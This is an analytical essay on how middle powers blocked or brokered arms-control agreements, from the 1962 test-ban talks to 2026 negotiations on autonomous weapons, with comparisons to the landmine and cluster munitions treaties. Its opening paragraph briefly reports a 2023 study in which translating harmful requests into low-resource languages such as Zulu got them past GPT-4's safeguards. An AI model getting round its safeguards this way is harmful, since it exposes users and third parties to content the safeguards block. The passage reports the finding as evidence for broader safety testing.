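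Access can also improve safety. According to Xinhua, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, told the Dialogue that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety and help set standards because AI infrastructure and frontier models are unevenly distributed. He was promoting China's own training programmes, but his point is sound. There is also evidence that models protect some users less well than others. Researchers at Brown University showed in 2023 that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu often got them past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A company that tests mainly in English may miss such gaps, which speakers of other languages are more likely to find.

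Safety advocates can accept most of this and still object that some forms of access are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy them and cheaply retrain the model to drop its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. If such a model helped a group make a dangerous pathogen, the disease would cross borders, and countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most, so they have at least as much reason as rich countries to want limits. The advocates can also point out that "access first" suits the sellers. American and Chinese officials were both willing to sign a declaration about spreading AI, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that it contained no concrete commitments.

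Supporters of access reasonably reply that limits should start with the few companies able to build the most dangerous models. Governments could require those companies to test for specific abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and to withhold models that fail, without restricting software that reads X-rays or a university's computing budget. Poorer countries would lose nothing they have now. But this reasoning also supports asking for such limits, and India left them out even though it held the chair and nearly ninety governments were prepared to sign. India could say that Washington would have refused, which is probably true, but that defense would be more persuasive if India had publicly asked.

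How much cheap access to AI conflicts with strict limits on it depends on the kind of access. A company that offers a model as an online service can watch for misuse, fix a fault for all users at once and cut off dangerous customers, so cheap access of this kind is compatible with strict limits. But governments that care about sovereignty do not fully trust such services, because the provider could also cut off a refinery. They prefer chips on their own soil and models they can download, which foreign companies cannot easily switch off but which are also hard for international inspectors to monitor.

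The Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to settle a similar conflict. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology under inspection. A similar AI agreement might give governments guaranteed service, shared testing facilities and a say in the rules if they accept limits on the most dangerous models. India, which never joined the treaty, would want to know who could suspend the service and on what grounds. Nobody has yet offered these states terms specific enough to answer that.

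## Blocking and brokering in earlier arms talks

India, Brazil and other states without nuclear weapons helped set the terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, although India never signed it and Brazil stayed out for thirty years. The treaty was one of several arms agreements that India, Brazil, Türkiye or similarly influential governments tried to broker or block. These cases are better evidence of middle-power influence than the unfinished talks on autonomous weapons, because their outcomes are known.

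### The eight-nation memorandum of 1962

By early 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests for more than three years. They disagreed mainly about how to detect cheating. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant seismograph, so the American and British governments wanted an international network of control posts and inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet government suspected that inspectors would spy.

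Eight nonaligned states joined the talks that spring, in a new eighteen-member disarmament committee in Geneva. They were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). On 16 April they proposed a compromise in a joint memorandum. Each country would run its own observation posts, and a commission of scientists would study the data. If the commission found a suspicious event, the government concerned could invite it to visit the site. The sponsors left it unclear whether the government had to issue that invitation.

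Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called this "the problem of the eight well meaning neutrals" in *Message From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy*. He complained that the right to start an inspection seemed to belong to "not the plaintiff but the court or even the defendant". He wrote that the American tests should go ahead unless the Soviets accepted international verification in principle. The tests began nine days after the neutrals' memorandum.

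The Soviet Union said it accepted the memorandum as a basis for talks. According to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, it took the text to mean national posts instead of an international network, which suited it. American diplomats responded with a show of interest. In the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, sent that May, they described "creating impression that we too are seriously exploring its potentialities" without giving up any of their own position. They also turned the debate into a dispute over whose reading was correct. The sponsors stayed out of it, because ruling on what their text meant would have put them on one side of the Cold War.

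The memorandum's sponsors had told the committee that they were offering new ideas, not a complete treaty. Because the memorandum was vague, both sides could easily accept it and just as easily ignore it. It still did some good. In a later UN General Assembly debate, a delegate said it had "certainly unfrozen the situation", even if the powers had not used it quite as the sponsors intended. But in November 1962, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Assembly was still considering rival texts, one from 37 nations and one from the United States and Britain.

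The two sides eventually narrowed their dispute over inspections to how many to allow each year. Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, reports that Washington came down from about twenty to seven, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three, and they never agreed on a number. After the Cuban missile crisis, the three powers settled for a smaller deal, signed in Moscow in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspections were not needed, and it used none of the arrangements in the memorandum. The three powers decided the outcome, though the eight had helped to keep the talks going.

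### Five principles for the nonproliferation treaty

The same eight states had more influence in 1965, when the subject was the spread of nuclear weapons. China had tested its first bomb the year before. Neither superpower wanted more nuclear rivals, and both had already submitted draft treaties. The eight could therefore concentrate on what the nuclear powers should give in return, instead of having to persuade anyone that a treaty was desirable.

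In November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted their resolution, which set five principles for the treaty:

- It should have no loopholes that would let any state spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly.
- It should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states.
- It should be a step towards disarmament, especially nuclear disarmament.
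- It should have workable provisions to make it effective.
- It should not prevent groups of states from keeping their own regions free of nuclear weapons.

Cyprus's delegate pointed out at the UN General Assembly's *1372nd meeting* (1965) that the principles drew on American, Soviet and nonaligned ideas. This mix made them hard for either superpower to reject.

The superpowers then settled, without the eight, their main dispute over whether NATO allies such as West Germany could share control of nuclear weapons, and they presented identical drafts in 1967. The 1968 treaty protects regional nuclear-free zones, as the eight had asked, and obliges its members to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, but it sets no deadline. India judged this balance unacceptable, and Brazil did not want the treaty either, although the eight had improved it. Mistry adds that India's new prime minister, Indira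 Gandhi, was in a weak position at home, and that a few Indian leaders had favoured signing.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Brazil's most successful nuclear agreement was at first with Argentina alone. In the 1970s and 1980s both countries kept parts of their nuclear programmes outside international inspection. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* reports that even after both returned to civilian rule, they kept open the option of "peaceful" nuclear explosives, which work much like bombs.

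Argentina and Brazil built trust slowly. They settled a dispute over the Itaipu dam in 1979, and in 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, which led to informal meetings of technical experts, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. Two surprises could have ended the process. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and in 1986 the Brazilian press revealed deep shafts at a military site called Cachimbo. Brazil quickly told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste, as Americas Quarterly (2015) recounts. That explanation is doubtful, since a later Brazilian president publicly sealed one of the shafts to show that the country was giving up its bomb project. But Presidents José Sarney and Raúl Alfonsín kept talking and opened sensitive sites to each other.

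In 1991 Brazil and Argentina founded a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear facilities. That December the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, agreed to work alongside it.

Sarney later boasted that "we did here in South America without international mediation" what the world was struggling to do with Iran. He was mostly right, because Argentina and Brazil decided the terms themselves. The United States had led other suppliers in withholding nuclear technology from both countries in the late 1970s, which made their programmes slower and more expensive, and Americas Quarterly credits a US congressman with a role in the first proposal for mutual inspections. The agreement is hardly an example of brokering, since Argentina and Brazil were themselves the two sides and no third party had to reconcile them.

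### The New Agenda Coalition in 2000

In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons lost the leverage that an expiry date had given them. Many felt that the nuclear powers were neglecting disarmament. NTI's *New Agenda Coalition* describes how eight middle powers responded in June 1998 by forming a group across the usual blocs. By the treaty's 2000 review conference Slovenia had left, and the remaining members were Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden.

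The five recognised nuclear powers wanted the conference to end with an agreed document, which required consensus. The coalition rejected their first wording and, according to The Independent, insisted that eliminating nuclear weapons was "an obligation and a priority and not an ultimate goal". After long negotiations the five accepted "an unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document* calls this much stronger than the language of 1995 and attributes it to the powers' wish to ease other members' frustration. A dispute between the United States and Iraq still almost made the conference fail at the end.

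The undertaking had no timetable. The Acronym Institute's *NPT Review Conference 2000, Final Document (excerpts)* (2000) lists bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force soon as the first practical step. The US Senate had rejected the treaty seven months earlier, and the United States has still not ratified it. At the 2005 review, the United States would not stand by the commitments of 2000, and the members reached no substantive agreement.

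Like Brazil in Geneva today, the coalition was more an advocate for one side than a broker. It got its wording because it could withhold something the nuclear powers wanted. Brazil has no such advantage over Russia and the United States, which do not need a result on autonomous weapons.

### The Tehran Declaration of 2010

Ten years later Brazil tried to mediate in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, this time with Türkiye. The Vienna Group (France, Russia, the United States and the IAEA) had proposed the original plan in October 2009. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad and receive fuel for a medical research reactor in return. Iran agreed in principle but then withdrew because it feared it would give up the uranium and never get the fuel. The IAEA's director suggested that Türkiye hold the uranium while Iran waited for the fuel.

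President Barack Obama endorsed this idea in a letter to President Lula on 20 April 2010. Crail's *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* quotes him urging Brazil "to impress upon Iran the opportunity presented by this offer". On 17 May Lula and Türkiye's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, got Iran to sign a declaration. Under the Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010), Iran would deposit the uranium in Türkiye within a month of a final agreement and receive 120 kilograms of fuel within a year. Türkiye would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" if the other side broke the terms.

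The quantity matched the earlier plan, but Iran had kept enriching uranium in the meantime. The estimates below of its total stockpile come from the French foreign ministry.

| | October 2009 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's low-enriched uranium | About 1,600 kg | 2,000 to 2,400 kg |
| Amount leaving Iran | 1,200 kg | 1,200 kg |
| Share leaving Iran | About 75% | 50% to 60% |
| Amount left in Iran | About 400 kg | 800 to 1,200 kg |

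By 2010 the swap had serious defects. About 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium is enough for one nuclear weapon if enriched further. In 2009 the swap would have left Iran well short of that amount, but by the higher estimate for 2010 it would have left enough for one bomb. Iran also said it would keep enriching some uranium to 20 per cent, which is closer to weapons grade.

Washington's handling of them was less defensible. Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said nobody had told his government that continued enrichment would kill the deal. American officials replied that they had raised the subject, and that Obama's letter was never a full statement of their position. The day after the declaration, the permanent members of the Security Council circulated a draft resolution on new sanctions that they had been negotiating for weeks. Russia publicly welcomed the swap, but Diehl, of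 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that the Russian president told Lula the sanctions package was almost ready.

On 9 June, Brazil and Türkiye voted against the sanctions, Lebanon abstained, and the other twelve Council members voted in favour. According to the UN Security Council's *6335th meeting* (2010), the Vienna Group's reply to the swap had arrived only hours before the vote. Türkiye's delegate said the reply's timing and negative answer had a "determining effect" on his country's position. The American delegate praised the two countries' good intentions but said the swap did not address the fundamental concerns about Iran.

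In the Wilson Center's *A Reflection on the May 2010 Brazil-Turkey Nuclear Initiative Toward Iran*, a Turkish scholar later said that the United States had "acted too hastily". That may be true, but Brazil and Türkiye also misjudged Washington's aims, thinking the swap would replace sanctions when the Americans had always planned to pursue both. Brazil had a commercial interest as well, as Diehl notes that it hoped to sell ethanol and other goods to Iran.

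### India and the nuclear test ban

India was among the first governments to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests. Jawaharlal Nehru, its first prime minister, proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing in 1954. India still supported a ban when the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, began negotiating one in January 1994.

India's attitude toward the nuclear test ban hardened after the extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1995, which gave the nuclear powers no deadline to disarm. India now wanted the test ban to include a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons. It also wanted to stop laboratory experiments that would let advanced countries improve their weapons without explosions. The negotiators accepted neither request.

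Mistry thinks domestic politics explains much of the change. India held an election in the spring of 1996, the treaty became unpopular, and a weak minority coalition took office. He argues that India could have signed if negotiators had finished in 1994 or 1995, and notes that Nehru signed the partial ban in 1963, shortly after China's army had defeated India's. This pattern rests on only a few governments, but it is a good reason not to treat a country's position as fixed.

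India announced on 20 June 1996 that it would not sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India later said it had been willing to let the others go ahead, so its refusal alone would not have stopped the treaty. The crisis came from the clause that set the conditions for the treaty to enter into force. Under a draft of 28 May, 37 states that hosted monitoring stations or laboratories had to ratify first, and India was one of them. On 26 June India withdrew its stations, which would have taken it off the list. Two days later the committee's Dutch chair, Jaap Ramaker, presented a new draft that instead listed 44 states with nuclear reactors, including India, which had no way to remove itself from that list.

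Britain, Russia and China insisted that the test ban take effect only after every state able to build a bomb had ratified it, and Pakistan and Egypt supported them. Pakistan called the ban "an all or nothing treaty", arguing that no state would accept a one-sided limit while its neighbour could still test. The United States and most other members preferred a more flexible rule, but Washington feared that reopening one clause would reopen the rest. India proposed that the treaty take effect after any 65 ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention had done. More than 170 countries have ratified the test ban, so under India's formula it would have taken effect more than twenty years ago, even without India's ratification.

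India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, objected that no country should lose "its right of voluntary consent" to a treaty, in the words of the UN Information Service's *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996). Ramaker replied that the clause imposed no legal duty on a state that stayed out. He was right about the law, but the clause would still make India responsible for the treaty's failure. India also had a fair complaint about procedure, because negotiators had changed the supposedly final draft to satisfy China on inspections and then refused to change it for India. According to the summary in ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, the American view was that India had made "unreasonable demands".

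In August India blocked the treaty in the conference and would not let members forward it to the UN in any form. Mistry records that Iran objected as well. But Iran let India take almost all of the criticism. Pakistan's delegate blamed a single country, and Iran's delegate spoke mainly about the rushed and exclusive negotiations.

According to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, Belgium then adopted the draft as a national text. Australia took it to the General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September, less than four weeks after India's veto in Geneva. The vote was 158 to 3, with 5 abstentions, and India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. Brazil and Israel were among the 127 sponsors. Russia and China declined to sponsor a text that had bypassed the conference, but they voted for it.

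### How a list of 44 states became a lasting veto

The Assembly adopted the treaty with the clause unchanged. Governments can get around an objection in a consensus forum by taking a treaty elsewhere, but a ratification requirement remains part of the treaty wherever they adopt it. India could now keep the treaty from entering into force simply by not ratifying it, as could any other state on the list.

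Members also cannot use the normal amendment procedure to remove the clause that keeps the treaty from entering into force, because the treaty can be amended only after it enters into force. States could write a new treaty or agree to apply this one provisionally, but they have not done either.

The governments that demanded the clause have mostly failed to meet it.

| State | Role in 1996 | Status now |
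|---|---|---|
| Britain | Insisted on the clause | Ratified |
| Russia | Insisted on the clause | Ratified in 2000, withdrew in 2023 |
| China | Insisted on the clause | Signed, not ratified |
| Egypt | Supported the clause | Signed, not ratified |
| Pakistan | Supported the clause | Not signed |

UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists 35 of the 44 as having ratified, including Brazil and Türkiye. The other nine are India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, the United States and the four in the table. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) announced the 179th ratification in July, but Tonga is not one of the 44, so the treaty came no closer to taking effect.

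India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. That September, India's prime minister promised the UN that his country would not delay the entry into force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty beyond September 1999. India still has not signed. Even if it ratified, eight other states would still have to do so before the treaty could become law. Israel, which sponsored the resolution adopting the treaty and then signed it, has benefited from this because it faces little pressure to ratify while the United States has not done so.

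The veto has done less damage than its opponents feared. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, says that every signatory complies, and North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998. A monitoring network already operates, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which matters more when governments distrust one another. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025. President Donald Trump also accused Russia and China of testing. Both deny it, and inspectors could have helped to check the claim.

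### When brokers and blockers succeed

Brokers did best when the great powers already wanted an agreement and needed something from the brokers. In 1965 the superpowers wanted other countries to give up nuclear weapons, and in 2000 the nuclear powers wanted a consensus document. In 1962, by contrast, the powers could choose a simpler deal that needed no neutral inspectors, and in 2010 Washington preferred sanctions. The agreement between Argentina and Brazil succeeded because it was regional and the two governments could carry it out themselves.

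The Iranian case complicates this, because Brazil and Türkiye obtained much of what Obama had requested in writing only weeks earlier. A great power has to want the deal when the broker delivers it, and by May Washington had nearly secured Russian and Chinese votes for sanctions. Oman had better timing, because both sides wanted to talk when it hosted secret meetings between American and Iranian officials in 2012 and 2013. Those talks helped produce an interim agreement in November 2013 and the full nuclear accord of 2015. Oman is much smaller than Brazil, and it offered a place to meet and a trusted messenger, not its own terms.

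Regional deals do not always work either. Pakistan told the 1996 conference that it had proposed a nuclear-free zone in South Asia and mutual inspections with India, somewhat like those of Argentina and Brazil. India had answered that it would accept only global measures, and it then rejected the global test ban too. The main difference is probably that India would still face a nuclear-armed China after any agreement with Pakistan. Argentina and Brazil worried mainly about each other, so mutual inspections dealt with most of the problem.

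Blocking worked when the rules required the blocker's consent and the other states had no better forum. India had a veto in the Conference on Disarmament, but its opponents could take a finished treaty to the UN General Assembly with the support of all five recognised nuclear powers. Blocking succeeded in 1991, when members of the 1963 partial test ban met to extend it to underground tests. A third of the members could call such a conference, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could each veto any amendment. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and it failed. A conference under Article 8 of the weapons convention could meet the same obstacle.

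Treaty supporters could also copy Australia and take the September elements to the General Assembly. But Australia had a complete treaty that the great powers would vote for, while the United States and Russia both oppose turning the elements into a treaty.

A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons takes effect once twenty states accept it. By default, it would therefore avoid the problem that has stalled the test ban treaty, which cannot take effect until every state on a list has ratified it. Cautious governments might still ask for such a list. India might do so to ensure that China was bound, much as Pakistan did with India in 1996, but it would then be demanding the kind of clause it once called unprecedented. India could protect itself with less damage by waiting to join until China had done so.

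### Who stood behind Russia in November 2026

On the opening day of the November review conference, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in the dispute over observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia also resisted the mandate itself, so India, Türkiye, Israel and the Gulf governments did not have to block anything alone. Brazil wanted the mandate. None of these states brokered the compromise. The role was unattractive, and a year earlier Varella (2025) had noted in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that it seemed difficult to find a delegation willing to chair the conference.

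In 1996 Iran opposed the test ban text, said little about its reasons and let a larger objector take the blame. India has not done this. It stood almost alone against the test ban and, thirty years later, against the resolution on regional arms control. Because of Russia, India did not have to argue its case at the review conference, but it had already made its views public.

Türkiye had been just as open in September about not wanting a treaty, and then it let the weaker mandate pass. This was free-riding, since Russia bore the diplomatic consequences of a result that Türkiye wanted.

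Israel is a closer match, since it has voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons only alongside the United States. But it publicly argues against new rules on legal grounds, so it relies on larger objectors more to share the criticism than to hide its views.

Saudi Arabia could be hiding its opposition, but its unexplained abstentions and its silence in Geneva would also fit an undecided government. The other Gulf monarchies supported the 2025 resolution, so there is less reason to suspect them of this.

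## Whether a treaty without the military powers is worth having

A veto in Geneva can stop a protocol to the weapons convention, but other governments can still write a treaty elsewhere. The veto's value therefore depends on what a treaty without the United States, Russia and China could achieve. If such a treaty would change how armies and arms companies behave, India or Israel could only delay rules on autonomous weapons. If it would change very little, a military power that withholds its consent has much more influence.

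### Going ahead or waiting

Campaign groups argue that willing governments can make law without the great powers, and that this law also affects states that don't join. They expect that, through stigma, companies will stop making a weapon that many customers have outlawed, banks will stop lending to companies that continue, and armies will face awkward questions when they use it. Løvold wrote after the November conference that states serious about protecting people would now have to pursue rules "elsewhere".

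Governments that want a treaty are more cautious in public. On 8 September the Philippine delegate said that autonomous weapons should not be a subject mainly for the great military powers, but like Austria, Ireland and Mexico she wanted negotiations within the weapons convention (United Nations transcript). Ministers and UN officials at a New York forum that month also wanted talks on binding rules to start at the November review conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former official of the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said the most committed states were "increasingly prepared" to go outside the convention if it stayed blocked (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). That is one observer's reading, and no government has yet announced negotiations outside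 the convention.

Singapore's delegate made the best case for waiting. He agreed that many would see a legally binding instrument as the gold standard, but warned that a premature one "would not be the gold standard that the world requires". He said it would hardly be effective without the states that build and operate these weapons. South Korea's delegate also wanted all major states in the process, and India objects to parallel mandates.

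They all fear fragmentation into several sets of rules with different members and definitions. French and American units on the same operation could then have different duties when using the same drone, and small foreign ministries would have to follow two sets of talks.

South Africa shares this fear but wants a mandate to negotiate now. Its delegate warned against moving the subject out of the convention. But a South African diplomat chaired the 1997 conference that finished the landmine treaty outside the convention, so South Africa is unlikely to oppose every such treaty on principle. Its position could change if the convention produces nothing by 2028.

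### Routes to a treaty

A protocol to the convention would bring in the military powers, but any member can block it. Before the November conference, Austria, Brazil and five other states proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador proposed a slower plan of fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

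Early in the conference week, a majority backed a protocol by 2028. On the last night its supporters retreated from a "protocol" to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to one with binding and non-binding elements. A draft from about two in the morning still included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three those words were gone, so the mandate does not require the experts to prohibit or restrict anything.

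A vague mandate can still lead to a treaty. Norway's delegate recalled in September how the convention had handled explosive remnants of war. In December 2002 its members told their experts to negotiate an "instrument" on the subject without deciding whether it would be legally binding, and within a year they adopted a binding protocol. But that mandate contained the word "negotiate", and the United States was willing to accept the result. The protocol deals mainly with clearing up after a war and requires much less of armies during the fighting.

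The UN General Assembly could adopt a finished text by majority, as it did with the test ban in 1996, or call a conference that decides by vote. About a third of UN members, including Iran and Indonesia, are outside the weapons convention and could take part. The Assembly's 2024 resolution already brought the subject to New York for consultations. Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's chair, described his Geneva mandate there as "a carefully crafted formula" (Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

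UNODA's *What can be done to support meaningful and inclusive disarmament outcomes* (2026) reports that diplomats often treat consensus as the default even where the rules allow a vote, because many governments think it makes a result legitimate and universal. The 163 votes for the October 2026 resolution therefore cannot all be counted as votes for a treaty.

A government can start a breakaway treaty by inviting others that already share its aim, and the participants set their own rules. In den Bosch said in March that some countries might pursue such a treaty elsewhere if the review conference could not agree (Le Poidevin 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). The conference reached only a weak agreement, but having one makes it harder to justify leaving before 2028.

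Supporters would have enough states to start negotiations. According to JURIST, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the November conference that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, nearly as many as the 107 that adopted the cluster munitions treaty in 2008. But a state that is "open to" negotiations in Geneva might not join talks that the United States and Russia boycott.

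### The landmine treaty

Governments have made four major arms treaties since 1997 after consensus failed, or without relying on it.

| Treaty | How governments adopted it | Members | Notable states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (1997) | Breakaway talks | 162 in June 2026 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Breakaway talks | About 110 | The same five, plus Brazil, Türkiye and the Gulf monarchies |
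| Arms trade (2013) | General Assembly vote | About 115 | United States, Russia, India, Israel, Türkiye |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Vote at a UN conference | 74 in October 2025 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

In May 1996 members of the weapons convention tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban, and 122 of them did. The ban requires its members to stop using, making and trading antipersonnel mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

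The treaty has had its clearest effect on production and trade. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, and about a dozen now make them or keep the right to, including India, Singapore and South Korea. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Open exports almost disappeared, and India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States stopped selling mines although they had not joined the treaty. That restraint weakened in November 2024, when the United States decided to send mines to Ukraine, which is a member. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes survivors protesting against the decision at the treaty's review conference that month.

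The treaty's effect on mine use is less clear. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. They rose again to at least 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The headline of ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise to Myanmar's civil war and Syria, and neither country belongs to the treaty. UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) names Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the recent users, and none of them belongs to it either.

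Members have made measurable progress in clearing mines. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) says that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed in 2025. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), more than half of the affected members reduced their known contamination in 2024.

The treaty was not the only cause of these changes. Several wars with heavy mine use had ended by the early 2000s, and the United States had suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty. The same public campaign probably produced both the treaty and part of the restraint among states that did not join. But the American case still supports the campaigners' argument about stigma, because the United States has barely used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War despite never joining.

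Some countries with something to lose also joined the treaty, including Belgium, France, Britain and Italy, which had been one of the largest exporters of mines in the 1980s. Their membership helps explain why the trade shrank so much.

### Five withdrawals

The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members, with 31 states outside it, before five members withdrew (Landmine Monitor, *Major Findings*, 2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five states cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Diplomatic Insight (2026) put membership at 162 in June, not the 161 expected after five withdrawals, so another state may have joined.

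The five countries that left are only 3 per cent of the treaty's 166 members, but all five border Russia, which never gave up its mines. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply. Singapore's argument fits this case well, because the members most likely to have to fight a non-member found the treaty hardest to keep.

Ukraine has tried to "suspend" the treaty during its war. Landmine Monitor considers this unlawful, since the treaty does not let a state leave during an armed conflict. The rule exists because a ban on a weapon is most needed in wartime, but it also gives a threatened government a reason to leave before a war starts. The other members have mostly stayed. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution promoting the treaty by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions and only Russia opposed, according to the United Nations.

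### Cluster munitions

The cluster munitions treaty followed a similar course. In November 2006 the weapons convention's review conference could not agree to negotiate on the subject, so Norway started talks outside it, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin eighteen months later. MAG describes the landmine treaty as the inspiration for the cluster munitions treaty.

The treaty has influenced companies in countries that have not joined it. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, had sold them to India and Saudi Arabia. It stopped production in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. In 2018 Elbit, an Israeli arms company, bought a competitor and said it would end that company's cluster munitions business. Banks and pension funds in member states had been selling their shares in such manufacturers, so campaigners can reasonably claim some credit for both decisions.

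The effect on armies was weaker. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that photographs of remnants in Lebanon suggested Israel had used newer types of the weapon there. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty.

The breakaway treaty also affected talks under the convention, where the United States proposed a protocol in 2011 that would have banned only older cluster munitions. Russia, China, India and Israel supported it. About fifty states, most of them members of the 2008 Dublin treaty, rejected it because they thought it would legitimize the remaining types. Their refusal protected the treaty's higher standard but left the main users with no specific rule. A breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons could lead to the same choice in 2028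 or later.

### The arms trade and nuclear weapons

In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the arms trade treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Brazil, Israel, Türkiye and the UAE voted yes, while India and the other five Gulf monarchies abstained. Of these ten governments, only Brazil has ratified it.

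The Arms Trade Treaty's members include some large exporters, such as France, Germany and, since 2020, China. Members must assess the risk that a buyer will commit serious crimes with the weapons or pass them on. But an exporter can join and still lose track of its weapons. Amnesty International found that Chinese bombs reached Sudan, probably through the UAE. Members think the treaty needs more direction and are working on a five-year strategy for adoption by 2027, according to Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026).

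The nuclear weapons ban is the clearest example of a treaty without the states it is aimed at. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for it, with one against and one abstention. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. By October 2025, the treaty had 95 signatories and 74 parties, according to the United Nations. Brazil has signed but not ratified it. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of the treaty.

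Some investors have stopped buying shares in nuclear weapons companies, and supporters of the nuclear ban treaty expect the stigma to build slowly. But almost all the treaty's members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining added little to their obligations. The landmine treaty did better largely because many of its members owned, made or sold mines.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

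Commercial pressure probably carries over best to an AI treaty. If most European governments joined, Turkish and Israeli companies would have to make compliant versions of their products for them, and would sometimes find it cheaper to sell those versions everywhere.

Stigma would be harder to build against autonomous weapons than against landmines. A deminer can recognise an antipersonnel mine by sight, and an injury from one is evidence that someone laid it. But a company can make a drone autonomous with a software update, and survivors could not tell whether an operator had approved the strike. The Kargu-2 case in Libya shows how long such doubt can last. The landmine treaty has no standing inspectorate and relies heavily on members' reports and campaigners' fieldwork, neither of which would reveal much about a drone's software.

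The landmine treaty suggests that the low price of drones may not rule out a ban. Some mines cost as little as three dollars, and the trade in them still collapsed. But armies gave up mines fairly easily because many officers thought them of limited use in modern war, and drones are much more useful. Deen quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Most of those drones have human pilots, but jamming gives both sides a reason to let drones finish attacks, or choose targets, without a pilot. Armed groups can also easily build their own drones from commercial parts.

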